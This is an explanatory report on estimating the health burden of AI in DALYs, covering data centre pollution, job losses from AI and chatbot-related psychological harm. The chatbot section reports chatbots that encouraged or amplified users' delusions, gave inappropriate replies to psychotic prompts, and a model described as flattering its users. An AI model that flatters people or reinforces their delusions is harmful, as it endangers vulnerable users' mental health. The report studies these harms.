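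The deaths are not spread evenly. In 2023 the health cost per household in the worst-affected county was about seven times the national average. Several of the worst-affected counties are in West Virginia, where coal plants supply data centres in neighbouring Virginia. Han and colleagues also found that the health cost of training the same AI model differed tenfold between locations. *The Environmental Costs and Geography of U.S. Data Center Expansion* (Hernandez-Cortes, Meng and Weber, 2026) examines how much of the projected growth in damage comes from where companies build and how much from their growing demand for power.

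### Deaths and asthma in one unit

To convert the 1,300 deaths into DALYs, an analyst needs the years lost per death, which Han and colleagues don't report. This illustrative calculation assumes 10 to 20 years, a range that includes both figures used earlier for a 70-year-old, 12 years from a local life table and 18 from a reference table:

1,300 × 10 = 13,000 YLL
1,300 × 20 = 26,000 YLL

For asthma, it uses the disability weight of 0.132 and assumes that a "case" means one day of symptoms:

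600,000 × 0.132 × 1/365 = 217 YLD

The total is between about 13,200 and 26,200 DALYs, and asthma contributes less than 2% of it. Even if every case lasted a week, asthma would add only about 1,500 YLD. But an analyst who mistook the 600,000 cases for people who have asthma all year would get 79,200 YLD, at least three times the loss from the deaths. Analysts therefore have to check what a "case" means before they use a disability weight.

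The high end of the total is about 0.001% of the DALYs lost worldwide in 2023. It is also small compared with the harm from other air pollution in the US, to which the WHO attributed 93,886 deaths in 2019.

### Dollar totals with different contents

Muller (2026), in *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy*, estimates that US data centres did $24.6 billion of damage in 2025. This total measures something different from the $20.9 billion that Han and colleagues project for 2028. About $20 billion of Muller's figure is the cost of greenhouse gases, valued at roughly $190 per ton of carbon dioxide, and only $4.59 billion comes from local air pollution. At an older carbon price of about $50 a ton, the total would be $9.9 billion. The cost of carbon includes losses such as property damage, so an analyst can't convert it into deaths by dividing by the VSL.

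Muller's estimate of the damage from air pollution alone is about $18 million per TWh, less than half of Han and colleagues' $38 million for 2023. Part of the gap comes from how the studies value deaths. Muller counts only deaths and uses a value of a statistical life of about $10 million, while Han and colleagues' total is about $15 million per death, including the cost of illness. Dividing Muller's $4.59 billion total by $10 million gives roughly 460 deaths, or 1.8 per TWh, compared with 2.5 for Han and colleagues. The two estimates are closer in deaths than in dollars, which is a reason to rank this pathway in DALYs.

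The dose-response function remains a large source of uncertainty in either unit. When Muller used a steeper function, the total rose to $30.7 billion. The cost of carbon didn't change, so the damage from air pollution must have more than doubled, from $4.59 billion to about $10.7 billion.

### Average or marginal pollution

Muller and Han and colleagues both use average attribution for their national totals. If data centres use 10% of a region's electricity, they get 10% of the pollution from its power plants. Marginal attribution instead asks which plants run more because of the data centres' demand. The difference can be large, as an invented grid shows:

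| Source | Electricity (TWh) | Deaths per TWh | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and wind | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Gas | 40 | 0.25 | 10 |
| Coal | 10 | 3 | 30 |
| Total | 100 | 0.4 | 40 |

Data centres use 10 TWh of this electricity. Average attribution assigns them 4 deaths. Marginal attribution assigns them 30 deaths if the coal plants would shut down without the data centres, or 2.5 if gas plants would cut their output instead.

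With average attribution, all users' shares add up to the total burden. If ten users each consumed 10 TWh and an analyst treated each one as the reason the coal plants run, their combined burden would be 300 deaths on a grid that causes 40. However, average attribution doesn't estimate what would happen without AI, which is the comparison a ranking of AI harms needs. Marginal attribution comes closer, but marginal rates usually describe how today's plants respond to a small change in demand, and data centres are large enough to affect which plants exist. Han and colleagues note that data centre growth is already delaying the closure of coal plants in some regions.

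Marginal rates suit decisions about where to run a particular job, and Han and colleagues use them for this. In their simulation, one technology company could cut the estimated health cost of its US data centres by about a quarter, from $393 million to $290 million a year, by moving work between 13 locations.

### How much of the load is AI?

Besides running AI, data centres stream films, store email and process payments. Muller's total also includes cryptocurrency mines, which Smith and colleagues leave out. The mines use 20% of the electricity in Muller's total and cause a quarter of the damage.

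Muller adopts an estimate that AI accounts for 15% of data centre electricity, which gives 38 TWh of use and $3.7 billion of damage in 2025, with most of the damage coming from greenhouse gases. Smith and colleagues found that 4.2 million of the 30.9 million servers in US data centres in 2024, or 14%, had accelerators, the specialised chips that run most AI. They expect AI servers to make up nearly 40% of the total by 2030. Servers with accelerators generally draw much more power than ordinary ones, so AI's share of the electricity is probably higher than its share of the servers.

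The next table is illustrative. It applies different assumptions to Han and colleagues' high-growth case for 2028, keeps the same 10 to 20 years lost per death, and leaves out asthma.

| Assumption about AI's share | Deaths from AI | DALYs |
|---|---|---|
| 15% of data centre load | 195 | 1,950–3,900 |
| 40% of data centre load | 520 | 5,200–10,400 |
| All growth in deaths since 2023 | about 830 | 8,300–16,600 |

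The highest DALY estimate is more than eight times the lowest. COBRA's low and high dose-response functions give numbers of deaths that differ by a factor of less than two. Better records of what data centres do with their electricity would therefore improve this estimate more than another cohort study of air pollution would.

### The Colossus 2 turbines

Both attribution problems are smaller when a data centre is built for AI and burns gas for its own power. Colossus 2, owned by Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, runs on gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, close to the Tennessee border. The state treats them as temporary, mobile equipment, so they don't need the permit that a power plant does. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (Qiang, Huang and colleagues, November 2026) reports what two satellites measured there.

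Researchers compared nitrogen dioxide levels within 5 km of the turbines with levels 10 to 20 km away, then compared the difference with that for the same days and hours in the two previous years. From April to July 2026, the local excess rose by about half the earlier average level near the site. This was the most unusual increase at any of 656 US urban locations since 2020. The excess extended downwind and grew as more turbines arrived, which makes another source unlikely. The nearest official monitors with recent data were at least 25 km away and would have missed it.

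The satellites measured only pollution, so deaths have to be estimated with a model. Qiang and colleagues estimated emissions from the turbines' types and operating hours, then used an air quality model to calculate how much particulate matter the nitrogen oxides form as they drift. This gave 4.4 deaths a year. A second model gave 6.0, and a dose-response function from a more recent study of US adults raised the main estimate to about 8.5. Assuming 10 to 20 years of life lost per death, 4.4 to 8.5 deaths correspond to 44 to 170 DALYs a year.

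About 82% of the deaths occur outside Mississippi, the state that authorised the turbines, so a health impact assessment that stopped at the state line would miss most of them. Only half occur within about 150 km of the site. The nitrogen dioxide itself stays much closer, in a hotspot where about 116,000 people live. Two-thirds of these people live in Tennessee, and 76% are Black. The estimate leaves out the direct effects of nitrogen dioxide on them, including childhood asthma, although the GBD has counted asthma from nitrogen dioxide since its 2021 edition. It also leaves out ozone and the particles that the turbines emit directly, so the true burden is probably higher.

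The attributed deaths also depend on the counterfactual. If Colossus 2 did not exist, the deaths from its turbines' pollution would not occur. If it existed but drew its power from the grid, other plants would burn more fuel. Per unit of electricity, the turbines' nitrogen oxides do about 3.6 times as much damage as the grid's. But the grid includes coal plants that emit sulphur dioxide and particles, and when these pollutants are included, the total damage from each source is about equal in the main model. The figure of 4.4 deaths is therefore a reasonable estimate of what this AI data centre causes through nitrogen oxides, but not of what the company added by choosing turbines over the grid.

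Forouzanfar and colleagues distinguish this kind of attributable burden from avoidable burden, the future loss that people can still prevent. Some of the turbines already have catalytic equipment that removes most nitrogen oxides from the exhaust. Fitting it to the rest would prevent about 88% of the deaths, or nearly four a year, without switching off the data centre.

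## Estimate the health loss from labour displacement

With labour displacement, as with data centre pollution, AI's share of the cause is harder to measure than the effect on health. Epidemiologists have compared the death rates of employed and unemployed people for decades, but nobody has a reliable count of the people who are out of work because of AI. An estimate needs both numbers:

burden = people out of work because of AI × healthy years that each of them loses

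### Jobs lost to AI

The most detailed evidence on jobs comes from the records of ADP, a US payroll company. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used these records to follow a fixed set of firms, which together employ 3.5 to 5 million people, through June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning how much of the work a language model could do. Employment at these firms has grown about 6% since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and about 4% in the most exposed group. They found no evidence of widespread job losses.

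Young workers are an exception. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew about 10% in the other three. If it had also grown by 10% in the exposed groups, it would be 1.10 times its 2022 level instead of 0.89, a shortfall of 1 − 0.89/1.10, or 19%. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

A shortfall of this size barely affects total employment. The age group held less than 10% of the jobs in the sample, and 57% of those were in the exposed occupations. The missing jobs are therefore at most 0.10 × 0.57 × 0.21, or 1.2%, of the sample's employment in 2022.

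It isn't clear how much of the gap AI caused. Some differences between exposed and less exposed occupations predate ChatGPT, and the gap is larger at ADP's clients than in national surveys. Adjusting for education changes the estimate most. In firms with records back to 2018, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations fell 17.9 percentage points relative to the least exposed. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the difference shrank to 9.1 points. Adding controls for interest rates and remote work reduced it to 8.0 points, with a margin of error that includes zero.

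They reply that education may be the channel through which AI acts, since language models are good at the kind of written knowledge that colleges teach. If so, controlling for education removes part of the effect they want to measure. They also point out that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and that the declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. These points make AI a plausible cause of some of the shortfall, but they don't provide a number for the formula.

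*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) cites a much larger figure from a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US. The report found that the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. Because the 1.5 million is measured against a trend, it includes everything that has pushed white-collar employment below that trend. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes besides AI.

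Both American studies trace the shortfall to reduced hiring, and the rate at which young workers leave or lose exposed jobs has fallen since 2022. The pattern is the same in France. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, reports that permanent hires of young people have fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. Contract terminations have fallen too, and total employment at firms that use AI intensively does not differ significantly from that at other firms. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the drop at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29.

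Remote work complicates the French result. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports that junior hiring in office occupations fell 28%, and that jobs people can do from home are also easier to automate. A firm that no longer wanted remote workers would therefore cut many of the same jobs as a firm that had adopted AI. In the ADP data, controlling for remote work alone lowers the 17.9-point difference only to 15.2 points.

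*Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026), a Statistics Canada study, found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025 regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI. It lists the aftermath of the pandemic, rapid population change and trade tensions with the US as alternative explanations for recent trends. CSLS (2026), a Canadian research centre, attributes more than 89% of the recent rise in youth unemployment to weak hiring, but the problem is worst among teenagers, few of whom work in the office jobs most exposed to AI.

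SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers, commissioned by the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon. About 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, about 6% said they had found a job that did not exist before AI, and 9% credited AI with a promotion. In a labour force of 160 million, 3% would be 4.8 million people, far more than the other evidence suggests. But the figure is based on fewer than 40 respondents, who may not know why their employer let them go. Employers' explanations aren't reliable either, because some firms use AI as a cover for redundancies they make for other reasons, according to DG Trésor, the French Treasury.

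### Deaths after a layoff

The health side of the formula has firmer evidence. *Layoff experience in adulthood and all-cause mortality among US adults, 1979-2022* (Yu, Kezios and colleagues, 2025) counted the jobs 7,234 Americans lost to layoffs between 1979 and 2012, then recorded deaths over the next ten years.

| Layoffs, 1979–2012 | People | Extra deaths per 10,000 person-years (95% interval) | Years of potential life lost per person | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
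|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,183 | comparison group | – | 1 |
| One | 1,514 | 18.7 (1.1–36.2) | 0.27 | 1.23 (1.00–1.51) |
| Two or more | 537 | 32.6 (2.7–62.6) | 0.39 | 1.30 (0.96–1.77) |

A hazard ratio compares the death rates of two groups over the follow-up period, so 1.23 means that people with one layoff died at a rate 23% higher than people with none. A person-year is one person followed for one year. Over ten years, 18.7 extra deaths per 10,000 person-years raise the chance of dying by 1.9 percentage points, or about one more death for every 53 people. The average loss of 0.27 years is misleading as a description of any individual, because most people in the group lost nothing during those ten years and each extra death took away about 14 years of life.

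The study counts only deaths from 2012 through 2022, so it leaves out, for example, someone who lost a job in 1985 and died by suicide in 1986. If layoffs caused many deaths before 2012 or after 2022, 0.27 is too low.

*Interventions to suppress the coronavirus pandemic will increase unemployment* (Rosén and Stenbeck, 2020) gives a second estimate, that if 100,000 more Swedes became unemployed, there would be 200 extra deaths a year, or 1,800 over nine years. Rosén and Stenbeck multiplied Swedish death rates by hazard ratios from a review of 42 studies, which compared unemployed people with working people and followed them for nine years on average. The ratios were 1.73 at ages 20 to 39, 1.77 at 40 to 49 and 1.25 at 50 to 64.

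That is 1.8% of the unemployed. Its closeness to the American 1.9% is probably a coincidence, because the Swedish numbers are inconsistent with each other. Rosén and Stenbeck expect 126 extra deaths a year among 50,000 men, an average rise in risk of 0.25 percentage points. But the largest rise they report for any age is 0.24 points, which the average can't exceed, so their death count is too high for the hazard ratios they used.

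They also calculate that an unemployed person loses about two years of life expectancy on average, more than seven times the American figure. The 1,800 deaths are too few to account for this. Even if each person who died lost 40 years of life, the total would be 72,000 years among 100,000 people, or 0.72 years each. The average loss could reach two years only if unemployed people's death rates stayed high long after the nine years ended, which the 42 studies could not show.

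One of the study's tables multiplies the two-year average by the number of deaths instead of the number of unemployed people. For men, 504 deaths × 2.1 years gives 1,058 years lost, which implies that a man who died at 50 would otherwise have died at 52. An analyst who used that total in a ranking would understate the loss at least tenfold. The hazard ratios are the only part of the study worth using.

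### Illness can come before job loss

All these comparisons could mislead if people lose jobs because they are already ill, which epidemiologists call health selection. A worker who drinks heavily, for example, is more likely to be dismissed, and is also more likely to die early whether or not they lose the job.

Data from Finland suggest that selection matters. Avendano, Moustgaard and Martikainen (2016), in *Are some populations resilient to recessions?*, linked employment and death registers for a sample of almost 700,000 people. In the slump of 1989 to 1996, when unemployment rose from 3.1% to 16.6%, men who had just lost a job died at 2.1 times the rate of men in steady work. In the recovery that followed, the ratio was 2.5. Selection would produce a lower ratio in the slump, because a deep slump puts many healthy people out of work, while in better times employers may be more likely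 to let go of unwell workers. Men who had found work again still died at 1.9 times the usual rate, either because unemployment had damaged their health or because it was already poor.

*Mortality following unemployment in Canada, 1991–2001* (Mustard, Bielecky and colleagues, 2013) tested for selection in another way. It followed 1.6 million people who had recently worked, 6.9% of whom were unemployed on census day in 1991. If the unemployed had lost their jobs because of illness, the sickest would have died in the first few years, and the gap in mortality between the unemployed and the employed would then have narrowed. For men, however, the hazard ratio was 1.36 up to 1996 and 1.37 afterwards. This is evidence against serious illness as the main explanation, but not against lasting traits such as heavy drinking.

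When Mustard and colleagues adjusted for occupation, education, marital status and similar differences, the men's ratio fell from 1.37 to 1.22 and the women's from 1.27 to 1.24. About two-fifths of the men's apparent excess therefore reflected differences that existed before they lost their jobs. The largest excess was in alcohol-related deaths, where the men's adjusted ratio was 1.70, compared with 1.11 for heart and circulatory disease.

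Plant closures offer a better test, because an employer that shuts a factory dismisses healthy and sick workers alike. Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, describes a 2019 study of 29 US counties where car plants closed between 1999 and 2016. Overdose deaths rose substantially among non-Hispanic white men aged 18 to 65. The researchers measured deaths in whole counties, so the result includes bar owners and suppliers' employees as well as car workers. The study supports a causal effect but does not give a loss per layoff that could replace the 0.27.

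### Robots and deaths in middle age

*Death by Robots?* (O'Brien, Bair and Venkataramani, 2022) comes closest to measuring the health effects of automation itself. It examined how industrial robots affected US deaths between 1993 and 2007. Places that add robots might already be in decline, so the researchers used differences in automation that local conditions did not cause. Among people aged 45 to 54, one more robot per 1,000 workers led to about eight more deaths per 100,000 men and four more per 100,000 women. Overdoses, suicide, homicide and heart disease all contributed, in proportions that varied with age and sex.

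In an illustrative region with 100,000 men and 100,000 women in that age group, one more robot per 1,000 workers would mean 12 extra deaths a year. If each person who died would otherwise have lived another 35 years, the loss would be 420 YLL a year.

This design estimates the effect of automation on deaths without counting layoffs, so it includes deaths among people who kept their jobs on lower wages or never got a job. That would be a great advantage for AI, but there is no obvious equivalent of one robot per 1,000 workers. A chatbot subscription isn't a comparable unit, since one employee may use it to check spelling and another to do the work of a colleague. The people affected also differ, since robots mostly replaced factory workers without degrees, while the AI hiring gap affects young people in office jobs.

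O'Brien and colleagues also found that more generous Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) and unemployment insurance reduced the deaths from automation among middle-aged men, especially from suicide and overdose. The health loss per job therefore depends partly on policy. The same layoff could lead to fewer years of life lost in a state with good unemployment benefits, and an estimate from the US in the 1990s may be too high for a country with public health care.

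### Why deaths can fall in a recession

The death rate often doesn't rise in recessions, although we would expect it to if job loss kills people. The economist Christopher Ruhm found in 2000 that deaths in US states fell when unemployment rose. Amy Finkelstein and colleagues later found the same pattern in the Great Recession of 2007 to 2009, which they attributed partly to cleaner air.

Both findings can be true because they concern different people. Suppose an illustrative region has a million adults, 10,000 deaths a year and a labour force of 500,000. Unemployment rises by one percentage point, so 5,000 people lose their jobs. At the rate Yu and colleagues found, this causes about nine extra deaths a year. There is also less traffic, and factories burn less fuel. If that lowers everyone's risk of death by 0.5%, about the size of the effect Ruhm found, 50 fewer people die. Deaths in the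 region fall by about 41 overall, although losing a job has made 5,000 people more likely to die.

The pattern does not hold everywhere. Avendano and colleagues found that, after accounting for people's own job losses, changes in regional unemployment had no effect on mortality for most Finns. They suggest that generous benefits may protect Nordic populations from economic swings. Men with university-level education were an exception. During the slump, each additional percentage point of regional unemployment was associated with a 7% rise in their death rate, mainly from heart disease and suicide. This association disappeared when the researchers measured the economy by the share of people in work. If it is real, it is worrying for AI, because many graduates work in jobs exposed to it.

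Subtracting the 50 prevented deaths from an AI estimate would usually be a mistake, because a recession prevents deaths by reducing production. A company that replaces clerks with AI keeps producing at least as much as before, so its delivery vans stay on the road, and the data centre adds pollution. Any reduction in deaths from fewer commuters would be much smaller. The subtraction makes sense only if AI displaces so many workers that the whole economy shrinks.

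### One million layoffs

Suppose that AI causes one million layoffs in a year, and that each costs as much life as a single layoff did in the American cohort:

1,000,000 × 0.27 = 270,000 YLL

The number of layoffs and the use of 0.27 DALYs per layoff are both illustrative assumptions. The result is at least ten times the 13,200 to 26,200 DALYs calculated for all US data centre pollution in 2028. This comparison is between one year's layoffs and one year's emissions, and it counts later deaths in the year of the layoffs or emissions that caused them. If the million layoffs were spread over four years, the annual figure would be 67,500 DALYs.

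The next table changes one assumption at a time. It assumes that years lost rise and fall in proportion to extra deaths.

| Assumption | YLL from one million layoffs |
|---|---|
| 0.27 years lost per person | 270,000 |
| Low end of the interval for extra deaths | about 16,000 |
| High end of the interval | about 520,000 |
| Half of the extra deaths would have happened anyway | 135,000 |
| Everyone had already been through one layoff | 120,000 |
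| Each extra death costs 27 years instead of 14 | about 505,000 |

The cohort's statistical uncertainty affects the result most, with a high estimate about 33 times the low one. At the low end, layoffs would cause no more health loss than data centre pollution. Uncertainty in the best-known number in this pathway can therefore reverse the ranking, even if everyone agrees that AI caused exactly one million layoffs.

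The row for an earlier layoff comes from people with two or more layoffs, who lost 0.39 years of life each, only 0.12 more than people with one. This difference is too uncertain to show that a second layoff does less damage than the first. But an analyst should count people as well as layoffs, because someone who loses two jobs may not lose twice as much life as someone who loses one.

The last row concerns the life table. Researchers often count years of "potential" life lost only up to a fixed age, such as 75, and the 14 years per death would fit someone who died at about 61. The GBD method would count roughly 27 years lost for the same death, so an analyst needs to apply the same life table to the layoff and pollution estimates before comparing them.

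Illness adds to the total. If one in 20 of the million people developed moderate depression for six months, with a disability weight of 0.40, the loss would be 50,000 × 0.40 × 0.5 = 10,000 YLD. The one-in-20 rate is invented. If the cases lasted two years, the loss would be 40,000 YLD. Neither figure includes lost life satisfaction, which DALYs don't measure.

Statistical adjustment alone is not enough to apply the cohort's result to AI layoffs. The cohort covered 33 years when most working-age Americans got health insurance through an employer, so losing a job could also mean losing access to a doctor. An office worker with savings and public health care might lose less. But someone whose whole occupation is shrinking may lose more, because similar work is harder to find than it was for a machinist laid off in an ordinary downturn. The Bank of Canada reports that unemployed people from highly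 exposed occupations are increasingly struggling to find jobs.

### People whom nobody hired

So far the evidence points mainly to missing hires. The layoff calculation doesn't cover these, because a graduate who never gets an interview has not been laid off. Multiplying the 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs by 0.27 wouldn't work either, because not everyone who would have held one is unemployed. Some are working in shops or hospitals, and others are still studying.

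*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau analysis, helps to separate unemployment from worse jobs. It found that among the most AI-exposed new graduates, initial employment was 5 percentage points lower and earnings were 13% lower, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. For every 100 such graduates, about five more are without a job at first. The others may be earning less, and the hazard ratios for unemployment don't measure the health loss from lower pay.

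For those without a job, the review behind the Swedish calculation is a better guide than the layoff cohort, because it compares people by whether they are working and not by how they lost a job. Suppose one million people aged about 23 spend a year unemployed because of AI. Assume that 0.05% of them would have died that year anyway, that the hazard ratio of 1.73 is entirely causal, and that each death costs 60 years:

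1,000,000 × 0.0005 × 0.73 = 365 extra deaths
365 × 60 = 21,900 YLL

This illustrative total is less than a tenth of the 270,000 YLL from a million layoffs. Few 23-year-olds die, so even a large relative increase in their risk of death adds few deaths. But if their risk stayed high for nine years, the average follow-up in the review, the loss would approach 200,000 YLL. The estimate depends on whether a bad start does lasting damage, which economists call scarring.

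The ADP data cover less than four years since ChatGPT's release, which is too short to observe scarring from AI, but older evidence gives some reason for concern. Rosén and Stenbeck cite a follow-up study of Sweden's 1990s recession in which deaths from alcohol and external causes rose with the length of unemployment. In Canada, CSLS reports that longer spells of youth unemployment can now last almost a year, more than twice as long as in 2023. Researchers could improve this estimate by following today's graduates through tax and death records and comparing those in more exposed fields with those in less exposed ones.

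### Models of a self-reinforcing slump

All the calculations above take the number of people out of work as given and assume that the rest of the economy carries on. The two 2025 papers by Occhipinti and colleagues ask what would happen if displacement were large enough to drag the economy down. In the *Bulletin of the World Health Organization*, Occhipinti and colleagues propose that there is a threshold in the ratio of AI capital to labour, meaning how much AI equipment and software an economy uses relative to its workers. Beyond it, the process feeds itself:

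firms replace workers with AI → households have less income → they buy less → firms need fewer workers

They argue that markets could not correct this slump on their own, and that government spending and lower interest rates might not work either, because the job losses would be structural. The article presents the threshold as a hypothesis and does not estimate deaths or DALYs.

The companion paper, *Generative AI may create a socioeconomic tipping point through labour displacement* (Occhipinti, Hynes and colleagues, 2025), estimates the economic effects by applying a system dynamics model to Australian data. The model simulates how quantities such as employment and income change one another over time. Even a moderate rise in the ratio of AI capital to labour could double labour underutilisation, which counts people who have no work or fewer hours than they want. By mid-2050, disposable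 income per person would be 26% lower (95% interval 20.6% to 31.8%) and an index of consumption 21% lower (13.6% to 28.3%). To prevent the fall in income, the economy would have to create new jobs at least 10.8 times as fast.

These results depend most on the model's assumptions about how quickly AI capital grows relative to labour, how many new jobs appear, and how strongly lost wages reduce spending. If AI made goods much cheaper, or if governments taxed the profits and paid the revenue to households, people might keep spending despite earning less from work, which would weaken the feedback loop. The 95% intervals cover variation within the model but not the possibility that this loop is wrong.

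Payroll data show no such slump as of mid-2026. Employment at ADP's clients is still growing, even in the most exposed occupations. This is only weak evidence against a threshold, because an economy that had not yet reached one would look much like an economy without one. It is also a poor guide to 2050, when AI systems will be far more capable than those behind the present hiring gap.

Adding the model to a ranking of health harms would require another conversion, from underutilised workers to years of life lost (YLL). In an illustrative labour force of 15 million with 10% underutilised, doubling that share would affect another 1.5 million people. At 0.27 YLL per person, that gives 405,000 YLL, but the 0.27 comes from a cohort that measured only layoffs, and many of these people would have too few hours of work rather than no job. The estimate would also leave out deaths that might follow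 if falling tax revenue forced hospitals to close. A slump this deep belongs in the ranking as a separate scenario with its own probability, which nobody has estimated.

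## Estimate psychological harm from chatbots

For chatbots, unlike labour displacement, exposure is easier to count than its effect on health. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, but nobody has a reliable relative risk for chatbot use. It isn't clear whether that risk is above or below 1, so the burden could be negative.

Many people have conversations with chatbots that might affect their mental health. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 UK adults and found that a third had turned to AI for companionship, social contact or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so daily. The University of Michigan's *AI and psychosis* cites RAND data showing that 22% of people aged 18 to 21 in the US use generative AI for mental health advice.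 Those are peak years for the onset of psychosis.

### Counting users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many ChatGPT users show signs of a crisis in a given week. The last column of this table is illustrative because it applies the 2025 shares to the 2026 number of users.

| Signs in a user's chats | Share of weekly users | People, if 1.2 billion use it |
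|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.8 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 840,000 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.8 million |

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users when OpenAI published these shares, so 0.15% came to 1.2 million people. The Tampa Bay Times' *GenAI can contribute to suicidal desires* (2026) opens with that number. It counts all suicidal people who use ChatGPT, including some who were in crisis before they opened the app and some who opened it for that reason. It therefore can't show how many people ChatGPT made suicidal.

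An analyst who ignored this could multiply 840,000 people by the disability weight for acute schizophrenia (about 0.77) and get roughly 650,000 YLD a year. That is more than twice the loss estimated for a million layoffs, and the analyst would be attributing every psychotic or manic episode among ChatGPT's users to ChatGPT.

The figures are rough even as counts of distress. OpenAI says it had to accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 out of a million users are planning suicide. The detection system catches 800 of them and wrongly flags 0.07% of everyone else, or 699 people. It therefore flags 1,499 users, or 0.15%, nearly half of them wrongly. The weekly figures also don't show how many people are affected in a year. The 1.8 million could be the same people all year or, at the other extreme, a different 1.8 million each week, or 94 million in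 total.

OpenAI also says an update cut the rate of replies that broke its guidelines on suicide and self-harm by about 65%. In *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, clinicians rated 474 replies from three versions of ChatGPT. Psychotic prompts were about 26 times as likely as ordinary ones to produce an inappropriate reply from the free version. A bad reply is one step in a pathway to harm, but neither source measures how often it leads to a hospital admission or a death.

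### The background rate

Any group of 1.2 billion people will include many suicides. At an assumed rate of 9 per 100,000 people a year, the expected number is:

1,200,000,000 × 9 / 100,000 = 108,000 suicides a year

This is the total if chatbots have no effect. It is about 2,100 deaths a week, and because these are weekly users, most of the people who died would have used a chatbot within days of their death. Families would find thousands of recent chat logs, some of them about suicide, even if the product were harmless.

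The next table shows what small changes in the rate would mean, assuming 45 years of life lost per death.

| Change in suicides among users | Deaths a year | YLL a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% fewer | −5,400 | −243,000 |
| 1% fewer | −1,080 | −48,600 |
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 1% more | 1,080 | 48,600 |
| 5% more | 5,400 | 243,000 |

A 1% increase in suicides would cause more DALYs than the 13,200 to 26,200 estimated for US data centre pollution in 2028, although the chatbot figure covers the whole world. A 1% decrease would be a benefit of the same size. Nobody could detect either change by comparing actual suicides with the expected 108,000, because the expected number is too uncertain. If the true background rate were 9.1 instead of 9, the expected number would rise by 1,200, which is more than 1%.

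Individual cases can't show whether chatbots raise or lower the number of suicides overall, because harms leave more evidence than benefits. Suppose chatbots contribute to 500 suicides a year and prevent 1,500. Some of the 500 families will sue, but the 1,500 survivors may not know that they would have died, and their cases won't appear in court records or newspapers. As with the skin cancer app, a ranking should still show the 500 deaths separately before subtracting the deaths prevented.

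### Case reports and health records

Northeastern University's *AI-human relationships are real and come with real consequences, researchers find* mentions a growing number of lawsuits over chatbots' role in deaths. A court can examine whether a chatbot contributed to one person's death, but its verdict won't show how chatbots affect everyone else. Chung and colleagues (2026) reviewed news coverage of psychiatric harm, using 71 articles about 36 cases according to Open Forum's *AI chatbots and mental health*. They found that the coverage concentrates on severe outcomes, particularly suicides among young people, and concluded that media reports cannot establish causality.

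Clinical records are less selective than news reports. *AI and mental health* (Petrova, 2026) describes a Danish study in which the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard and two colleagues searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings. They found matches in the notes of 126 patients. The researchers judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of them, including 11 with delusions, six with suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and five with eating disorders. Another 32 had used chatbots in ways that seemed helpful, such as keeping them company or teaching them about their symptoms.

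Dividing 38 by 54,000 gives 0.07%, but this isn't a rate of harm, because staff didn't routinely ask patients about chatbots. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard calls the cases the tip of the iceberg. That is probably true, but the records must have missed helpful uses too. The researchers also acknowledge that patients might have got worse anyway. OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), an entry in an AI incident monitor, nevertheless states that chatbot use "directly led to" the harm.

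*Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* reports a similar search at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, covering December 2022 to April 2026. It found 73 patients with psychosis whose notes mentioned AI, and three raters classified 28 of them as having "AI psychosis". Of those 28, 17 were having their first psychotic episode, and in 18 the chatbot mainly amplified distorted ideas. Another 28 patients had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use.

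Most of the AI psychosis cases came after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for flattering its users. This fits a causal explanation, but chatbot use was also growing, and doctors may have become more likely to record it. Many first episodes of psychosis would coincide with chatbot use even if AI had no effect. At an assumed rate of 27 per 100,000 people a year, 1.2 billion users would have about 324,000 first episodes annually.

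Chat logs can show more about how a single case developed. *You're Not Crazy* describes a woman whose chatbot encouraged her delusions. The delusions resolved after hospital treatment with antipsychotics, but her psychosis returned three months later. By then she had stopped the medication, restarted prescription stimulants and continued her immersive chatbot use, any of which could have contributed. Sarma, a researcher quoted in UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, calls the general difficulty of identifying the cause a "chicken and egg" problem. A person who is becoming manic may stop sleeping and chat all night, so heavy use could be an early symptom.

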